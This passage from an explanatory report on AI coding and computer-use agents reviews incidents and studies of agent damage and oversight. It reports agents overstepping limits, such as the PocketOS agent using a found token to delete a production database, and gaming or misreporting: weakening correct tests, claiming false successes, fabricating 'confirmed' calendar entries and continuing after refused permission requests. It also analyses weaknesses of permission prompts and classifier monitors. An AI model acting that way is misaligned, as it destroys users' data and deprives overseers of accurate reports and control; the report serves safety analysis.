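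As a simplified example, suppose the folder `mirror` contains `prices`, a junction to `C:\live\prices`. A script that removes `mirror` has to empty each folder inside it first. If the script treats `prices` as an ordinary folder, it deletes the live files. Every path in its log still begins with `mirror`, so the log looks correct. A safer script would remove the junction without entering it, or find each file's real location and stop if it was outside `mirror`.

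The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. A copy on another machine would have survived. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that many of the developer's readers criticised him for not keeping one. InternetUA mentions suggested ways to recover the files, such as Windows' shadow copies, but no successful recovery.

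Unlike Replit's agent, this one reported the damage at once and told the developer to stop and read its message. But the deletion had already finished, after only 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the error to a clean-up script that the agent had written. All of these details come from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

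Redirected folders may have caused a similar loss with Codex, though this too is one person's account. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports losing about 240 gigabytes from a downloads folder and other locations. The user had moved standard Windows folders, such as Downloads and Documents, from drive C to drive D, and had also asked the agent to move some source code there.

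### A shortcut with a powerful password

The PocketOS case is the best documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026 its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database. The main sources are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog.

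| Stage | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A routine task in the staging environment | Crane |
| Obstacle | Some credentials didn't match, so the agent decided to delete a volume (a unit of disk storage) | Crane |
| Access | The agent found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account | Both |
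| Command | One web request calling `volumeDelete`, which Railway's API carried out immediately | Both |
| Loss | The production database disappeared, along with the backups customers could see | Both |
| Recovery | PocketOS first restored a copy that was three months old | Crane |
| | Railway later recovered all the data | Abdelwahab |

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he didn't know it could delete anything. Rental customers arrived to collect cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote his post before Railway recovered the database, so its statements about permanent loss are out of date.

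Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have used a weaker token. Crane says that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that the process didn't make this option obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably have failed on a production volume. But the three token types Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they reach, not in which operations they allow, so Crane seems right that he couldn't have created a token just for managing domains.

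Several causes combined here. The agent met an obstacle and chose a destructive way around it. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which would also make this a case of the wrong target. The token gave it enough access to carry out the deletion. PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent, and Cursor's standing instructions also prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

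Written instructions failed for different reasons in these incidents. PocketOS's agent had identified its action as a deletion, so it could have followed the rule against destructive commands. But the agent that followed the junctions apparently didn't detect that it was affecting the live files, so a more strongly worded instruction would have made no difference.

### What incident reports can show

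These cases prove that the causes are real, and even one can reveal a weakness worth fixing. Railway changed its API after the PocketOS deletion, and Replit began to separate test and production databases after the Lemkin deletion. But incident reports, like the bug reports about coding agents, can't show how often agents do damage, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

Without the total number of runs, it is also impossible to compare products by counting reports, because a widely used agent can have more reports even if it is safer. Suppose one agent has ten reported deletions in ten million runs and another has five in one million. The first has more reports, but its rate is one per million runs, compared with five per million for the second.

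Reported cases are also atypical. A large loss with an apology from the agent spreads quickly on social media, but few people write about a deletion they reversed in a minute. Several articles may also share one source. The four articles on the 48,000 files all rely on the same Reddit post, so they don't corroborate one another.

Incident collections and news articles can introduce errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered everything. The entry on Replit in AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* is worded more cautiously, with "reportedly" attached to the main allegations. The news article *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Cursor is another company's product that can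 run Anthropic's models.

Those who publish these accounts may also have something to gain. Crane had contacted lawyers when he wrote his post, and Abdelwahab's article promotes Railway's newer tools for agents. Docker has published a series of "horror stories" about coding agents that promotes its own product for confining agents to a workspace. These interests affect which stories get attention and which remedies their publishers recommend, but they don't make the stories false.

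Docker's series includes the case of a developer who asked Claude Code in December 2025 to clean up packages in an old code repository and lost the entire home directory. No reasonable reading of that request covers a home directory, so a badly written command may explain the loss better than the vague phrase "clean up". Controlled tests can separate these explanations because researchers can change the request and the files one at a time.

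### Harmless requests in controlled tests

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, reworded task requests from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. For each task, a language model proposed a harm that might plausibly occur and a small change in wording that might make it more likely. The new request still had to be realistic and harmless. An agent then carried it out, and the software revised the wording based on what happened and tried again.

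In one task, an agent had to create a user account with limited rights on a computer that allowed remote login. After a slight change in the task's wording, the agent turned on password login for the whole machine. The new account worked, but every other account was now easier to attack.

The researchers prepared 361 altered requests. The method eventually produced harmful behaviour from Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 72.5 per cent of the requests involving operating-system tasks and up to 60.8 per cent of those involving several applications. It also produced harmful behaviour from Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Operator. People verified 117 of the successful requests, and many of these also worked on agents that the researchers hadn't used to develop them.

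The method searched repeatedly for wording that would cause trouble, so its success rate resembles pass@k more than an average failure rate. These rates therefore don't mean that an agent does harm in most ordinary tasks. The study shows that harmless wording can lead to serious damage, but not how often users choose such wording.

Jones and colleagues also define harm narrowly. They count cases in which the agent deliberately works towards an unsafe result because it has misunderstood the user's intention, and exclude slips such as pressing Delete instead of Save. This definition probably covers the PocketOS deletion but not the one through the junctions. To tell deliberate actions from slips, the researchers rely on the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

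In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built 45 tasks from 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete. They kept the requests the same but added a hazard to the computer's contents, such as an extra file that a careless command would overwrite or a protected entry in a settings file. Each task could still be completed safely, but the unsafe way was often easier.

The agent finished all 45 tasks, 28 of them (62.2 per cent) safely. In the other 17 (37.8 per cent), it did what the user had asked but also broke a safety condition, for instance by changing something outside the task. Adding the best automatic reviewer reduced unsafe completions to 15. Safe completions stayed at 28, so the reviewer appears to have turned two unsafe completions into failures rather than safe completions.

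The sample is only 45 tasks, so the true rate of unsafe completion on tasks like these could be anywhere from about 25 to 52 per cent. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because everyday folders don't contain a hazard placed there for every request. But the hazards are of an ordinary kind, such as a folder of holiday photos that may contain the only copy of a scanned passport, which a request to sort the photos is unlikely to mention.

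### Permission that outlives its task

Many agents now keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. An instruction that was sensible for a trivial job can then affect a serious one weeks later. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Trap* with five Claude models and GPT-5.6.

Each agent first did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a new session with a high-stakes task. In 200 scenarios, inspecting the situation would reveal a reason to ask the user first. In another 100, the agent could find the problem by running an optional check. A model rated the chores a median of 2 out of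 10 for danger and the later tasks 9.

In some sessions, the user instead asked the agent to prioritise speed. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check.

| Later task | No memory (%) | Note about not asking (%) | Note about speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life, should ask the user | Under 1 | 79 | 51 |
| Coding, should ask the user | Under 1 | 81 | 57 |
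| Coding, should run a check | Under 1 | 66 | 72 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did better, but with a note about not asking, it still acted unsafely in 35 to 58 per cent of cases, up from under 1 per cent. Although the chores involved only code, the notes affected everyday decisions about as much. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

The user had told the agent to stop asking. That is a reasonable defence for the first two rows of the table, although few people would expect a remark about a to-do file to cover a large payment. The instruction doesn't explain the last row, because running a check wouldn't have interrupted the user, and nobody had told the agent to skip checks.

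Much of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. If the original instruction was "delete this file without asking", an accurate note would record both the permission and the file. Agents usually kept the permission and dropped the context. Of 599 notes in the experiment, 93 per cent were broader than the user's instruction. One read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers' simple model of the effect assumes that acting without asking is safe only in the original context. An agent that follows an accurate note then never acts unsafely, while one that follows a broad note does so whenever a new task falls outside that context. If 95 of the next 100 tasks are unrelated to the original chore, the agent with the broad note will fail to ask in all 95.

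More accurate notes would help but wouldn't be enough. Even when given the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the two models in the main comparison still generalised from it and acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases. Notes judged to be broader also didn't reliably cause more harm, so a user who reads an agent's notes can't be sure of spotting the dangerous ones.

Batches were especially risky. In 47 of the scenarios, the agent had to apply a list of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 per cent of the time, whether its memory was a note or a transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 33 per cent of the time with no memory and 63 per cent of the time with a note. A shopkeeper who gives an agent an approved list of 240 refunds takes a similar risk if one of the refunds is wrong.

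An agent can also learn a bad way around an obstacle from notes. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents correctly repaired outdated tests for programs that worked and that they weren't allowed to change, then recorded the procedure in notes. Later they met 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program was broken. In one, the program kept certain records for 0 days instead of the required 3,650. The agents should have left the failing tests alone and reported the faults, but the notes led agents to weaken correct tests. This hides the fault from everyone else, and a fault like the one in that program could delete records ten years early.

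The effect was also large on an outside benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification. With notes about outdated tests, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 per cent. Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed, so the problem isn't inevitable.

All of these tasks were simulated, and the researchers loaded the note into every later session. A wrapper that retrieves only relevant notes might do better, provided it left a remark about a to-do file out of sessions involving payments.

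### Limiting what the agent can reach

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The table gives a rough assessment, based on the published accounts, of which limits would have prevented the four main incidents.

| Limit | Replit | PocketOS | Prisma migration | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
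| Separate credentials for test and live systems | Yes, with a separate test database | Yes, if the agent could find only a staging token | Probably | No, because the agent used ordinary file access |
| Read-only access to live data | Yes | Not for this token, since managing domains requires changes | Probably | Yes, if it covered the live folder |
| Sandbox that limits files | No | Only if it hid the file with the token | Only if it hid the live password | Yes, if it checked where links led |
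| Sandbox that limits network addresses | No | Yes, if it blocked Railway | Yes, if it blocked the live database | No |

No single limit covers every case. Separate credentials protect databases and online accounts, but deleting files on the user's own computer may not require a password. A file sandbox can protect a home directory but not a database that the agent reaches over the internet.

Separate credentials work only if the agent can't find the powerful ones. In the PocketOS case, the agent didn't need the token for its task but found it in an unrelated file. The coding-agent trials by Alier Forment and colleagues support this, since removing credentials was much more effective than telling an agent which interface to use. A developer should therefore search for old tokens on any machine where an agent has a shell, and delete or replace any that are no longer needed.

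Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. Using it would have removed the main weakness in the PocketOS case. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed list of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool, and an agent that also has a shell can still use an old token left behind by another program.

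Separating test and live data doesn't fully protect the live data either. Replit's current documentation states that its agent can't modify the production database. However, publishing the app also applies any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database to the production one. If the agent deletes a column that looks unused in the test data, publishing could remove the same column from production, along with everything customers had stored in it. The user therefore has to inspect structural changes before publishing.

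Read-only access is a good default because much of an agent's work consists of looking things up. It prevents accidental deletions, but the agent can still disclose private data. Its main drawback is that somebody has to grant more access when the agent needs to change something. People often avoid this by granting broad access from the start, and Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token on Railway gave the token more permissions than the work required.

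A sandbox has to distinguish files the agent may read from files it may change. In the case of the 48,000 files, the agent needed to read the originals to copy them, so hiding them would have made the job impossible. Making them read-only would have allowed the copying and blocked the deletion. The sandbox would also have to apply the rule to a file's real location. If it checked only that a path began with `mirror`, it would have allowed all the deletions.

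A sandbox can't protect files that the agent has to change. Most of the hazards in OSGuard involve such files, because the agent needs access to the document or settings file that it might damage. The agent can work on a copy instead, and a person or program can compare the copy with the original before the original is replaced.

For the refund task, the shopkeeper could give the agent a read-only login to list the late orders and calculate the amounts. After checking the list, the shopkeeper could give it a second login that works for one hour and can refund only those orders, up to those amounts. The agent then couldn't delete an order, refund a November purchase or pay more than the agreed total, even if it misread its instructions or acted on an old preference for speed. It could still pay an incorrect refund if the shopkeeper had approved a list that contained the error.

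## Approving actions before they run

Even an agent with narrow credentials can misuse them, for instance by refunding the wrong order. Many wrappers therefore hold an action until a person or a second program approves it. This works only if the approver can tell a bad action from a good one, which often takes more information than the text of the command contains.

### What the approver sees

Products use four main arrangements, often in combination.

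| Arrangement | What the approver sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A permission prompt for every action | The exact command or call, just before it runs | What the command will actually affect |
| A list of allowed commands | A pattern that the user approves in advance, such as any command that starts with `python` | The commands that will later match the pattern |
| Approval of a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The exact calls, which the agent hasn't written yet |
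| An automatic reviewer | The user's messages and the agent's calls, plus tool results in some products | Limits the user never stated, and sometimes who owns the target |

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent asks to run `create_refund(order_id=1077, amount=29.50)`. The prompt shows the whole call, but not whether order 1077 was late. The text of a shell command also doesn't show which account it will use or where a link inside a folder leads. A careful approver would have to look these things up each time.

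Lists of allowed commands spare people that effort on routine work. Allowing `git status` is safe because the command only reads, but allowing every Python command lets the agent run any program it might write. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a permission rule applies to the call that starts a program, not to the requests the program then sends to other services.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reported that 5 per cent allowed any command and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case they would represent about a quarter of all users.

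Reviewing an agent's plan can reveal misunderstandings that a person would miss when approving each action separately. For example, the plan "Refund the full price of every order placed in October that arrived more than seven days late" shows a shopkeeper how the agent has interpreted "October order" and "refund", but not whether it will pick the right orders.

An automatic reviewer is a second model that decides, in place of the user, whether an action may run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't read the agent's own messages, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't read tool results either, since those may contain planted instructions. Without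 the messages and results, the classifier can't always confirm an action's target. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

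Users don't always know which arrangement applies. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action that needed a permission, and users couldn't grant it in advance. Michael and Roesner conclude that these products often force users to choose between constant prompts and a reviewing model they have little control over.

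### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic published the largest direct test of permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most Claude Code plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

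| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

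The table also suggests that a tired or hurried person adds little as a second check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it was announcing in the same post. The testers probably did worse than they would at work, because they were on unfamiliar projects where they had nothing to lose and couldn't easily tell which files mattered. They may also have assumed that nothing in a study could do real harm. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual.

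The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing too many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester saw it. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

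The comparison with auto mode also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The 89 per cent is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went too far.

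The prompts in this experiment described each action and its consequences in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to spot one bad command in a long series, so the two figures are compatible. They suggest that people can judge a small number of requests they understand, although some of Yan's participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass.

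### How people handle prompts at work

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them. An attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if that share were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people give them more thought, but a plan also offers more to disagree with, and a developer may reject a safe one because another design would be better.

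Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet, outside APIs or connected tools. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one type.

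Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were hardly more careful when approving actions. Of this group, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code can be reviewed later, but an approver has to predict an action's effect in the middle of other work, and that effect may never appear in the code.

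Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warnings alone won't make people read approval prompts, though it doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes them careless.

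These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. A quick approval also isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who has seen the same harmless command 40 times has little reason to study it again.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Interviewees also mentioned deadlines, and one said that stopping every ten seconds to click defeated the purpose of working faster.

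About 77 per cent of participants checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to allow read-only access. But 62 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent would never give it full administrator rights. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup.

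Refusing a request may not stop an agent from trying another approach. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need a way to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, as well as a single command.

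They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that does this. When a simulated user approved 95 per cent of requests, the system began to skip some check-ins on low-risk plans but kept them for security-sensitive files. The average Claude Code user has a 97 per cent approval rate, so a system like this might give them fewer check-ins even though they never chose that.

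### False alarms and missed actions

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it still has to balance the risk of blocking harmless actions, which slows the work, against the risk of allowing harmful ones, which defeats its purpose. In March 2026, Anthropic measured both kinds of error by running the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier's fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and its slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them.

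| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth but more than doubled the misses. Suppose 10 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are harmful. The fast filter alone would catch about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions, so only one alarm in 90 would be real. Both stages together would catch about eight and block 40 harmless actions, so one alarm in six would be real. A person could reasonably review 48 alarms, but probably not 860.

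Anthropic tested the classifier on only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The company acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It has since given the classifier more information about what some actions would affect. For example, the classifier now receives information about which changes are unsaved before a command that could discard unsaved code.

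Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the automatic reviewers in three products on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate in all three (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*).

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The comparison is a useful check on the tester study because the work was real. But users of the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work, a model graded the harm, and the percentages don't apply to unflagged sessions.

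### Rules written in advance

Some of these errors occur because the user never stated what was allowed. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request that set out its limits. If the task was to clean up old files, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and project. On the same recorded actions, the reviewers' miss rate fell to between 8 and 26 per cent. False alarms, in which they blocked permitted actions, fell from between 10 and 42 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent.

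Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When Yang's team ran the 128 tasks again with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them. The share of tasks with the correct end state rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex. But the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A shopkeeper who forgets to tell the agent to exclude wholesale customers wouldn't get the same protection.

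Standing rules can cover every task, but they need precise boundaries. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that read a proposed action and estimate the probability that it breaks each rule in a set. With one-sentence rules, such as a ban on permanently deleting data, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 89.3 per cent of violations but also flagged 30.6 per cent of 252 harmless actions.

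False alarms add up when a model checks many rules at once. If each of 23 rules wrongly fired on 1 per cent of harmless actions, and did so independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99^23 ≈ 21 per cent.

Beno then added examples of what each rule covered and what it didn't. Jev's detection rate rose to 98.2 per cent, and needless interruptions fell to 4.8 per cent. In a later test on new scenarios, detection also rose, from 84.6 to 95.6 per cent. All the actions were synthetic and other models labelled them, so the rates in real use could be worse. Beno also works for a company that sells this kind of check.

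Ordinary users may not write such decisive rules. In a second group of Yan's experiment, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, so most decisions still required a prompt. The number of prompts per person fell from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only 39.6 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6 per cent in the group that reviewed every action individually.

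Participants approved most of those actions when asked, rather than allowing them in advance with a rule. They still felt as much in control as the other groups did. Choosing "ask" is understandable for purchases, because the categories were broad and "never" could have blocked a purchase the user wanted. That doesn't explain why 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private data. All of the private-data requests in the simulation were excessive, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, although participants couldn't have known that when they chose.

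### Asking about fewer actions

If reviewers pay less attention as approval prompts accumulate, asking about one more action can make all the others less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this with a simulated reviewer. In the simulation, protection improves at first as the reviewer sees more actions, then declines as fatigue sets in. This pattern depends on an assumption about how people tire, not on measurements, so developers can't use it to determine how many prompts are too many.

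The evidence favours reserving human approval for a few actions with serious consequences. An agent can usually read an order or run a test without asking, but a person should decide whether it pays money, deletes the only copy of something, contacts customers or changes a live system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

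No experiment has compared a few well-designed prompts with many ordinary ones. Yan's results show that showing fewer prompts isn't enough if people approve all of them. The content of the prompts probably matters too. Wu and colleagues propose that agents preview what an action will change, but they present the benefit as a hypothesis for others to test.

For the refund task, the wrapper could let the agent look up all 240 orders without interruption. If 30 qualified, the shopkeeper would see one table instead of 30 prompts that each showed an order number and a sum. The table would list each customer's name and type, the promised and actual delivery dates, and the amount, with a total at the bottom, so the shopkeeper could spot a wholesale customer or an order that was only four days late.

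The wrapper should fill in the table from the shop's own records. If the agent wrote it, a misread date would look as convincing as a correct one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that human approval is meaningful only if the person can see, independently of the agent, what is happening.

Reviewers may still skim a long table, so it would help to put the largest refunds and the borderline cases at the top. The approval should cover only the refunds listed, and the wrapper needs to check each record again just before it pays, in case someone has already refunded the order.

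## Checking the result and undoing mistakes

Suppose the shopkeeper has approved a list of 30 refunds and the agent has finished. The shopkeeper still needs to check whether the agent paid those refunds and nothing else. Evidence can come from the agent's closing summary, its log of calls, a diff (a list of differences between the records before and after the run) and the end state.

| Evidence | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
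|---|---|---|
| Summary | A misreading of the request, if the agent states its interpretation, and failures the agent noticed | Anything the agent overlooked or misreported |
| Log of calls | Wrong values, repeated calls, ignored error messages and broken rules about how to do the work | Missing calls, incomplete results and the effects of a script that appears as one line |
| Diff | Unrequested changes, such as a deleted customer record | Changes the agent should have made but didn't, and effects outside the compared records, such as emails |
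| End state | Missing, duplicate or wrong refunds | How the agent got there, and anything the check doesn't cover |

An agent's summary of its work is the quickest evidence to read but the weakest. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work in every trial, although an external check accepted only 44 per cent of the submissions. Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished, 75.8 per cent of failures were false successes.

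An agent that makes a false claim can also create records that seem to support it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have booked flights without looking at the page that would have confirmed the booking. The agent then added two calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Anyone who checked only the calendar would have believed the trip was booked.

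Logs often contain evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72 per cent of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A person may also struggle to find such evidence in a log. *HANSEL* (2026) points out that a shopping agent may log many repeated searches that contribute nothing to its answer.

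An end-state check avoids that reading, but it can't show whether the agent followed instructions about how to work. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Stripe. Some tasks had extra instructions, such as checking a prerequisite before acting. In those tasks, 30.6 per cent of failed attempts passed every check of the records and the final message but broke an instruction. The researchers chose the instructions to cause mistakes, so the share is probably lower in ordinary work.

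The records can also be right when the customer has received wrong information. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline conversations in which GPT-5 got full marks for the end state but a model reading the log flagged a problem. The problem was real in 30 of them, such as a misstated cancellation rule or a wrong fare. But log checks can produce many trivial findings. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 449 of 723 violations by Claude were cases of Claude writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

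### How well people read logs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a browser agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene while the agent worked. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the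 cart contained only two.

The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants rejected 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, so these figures don't allow a fair comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

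For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
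| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from accepting correct answers. Participants were also more confident in their mistakes when they missed an error using the new interface.

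The green ticks next to the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. The study was small, and many participants redid the task in a browser, which may have narrowed the differences in the results. People would probably check less in everyday work.

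### Checking the state separately

One developer's small experiment shows how much a separate check can add. The developer tested two models as browser agents on four tasks, running each combination 20 times, for 160 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the web page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and never shown to the agent.

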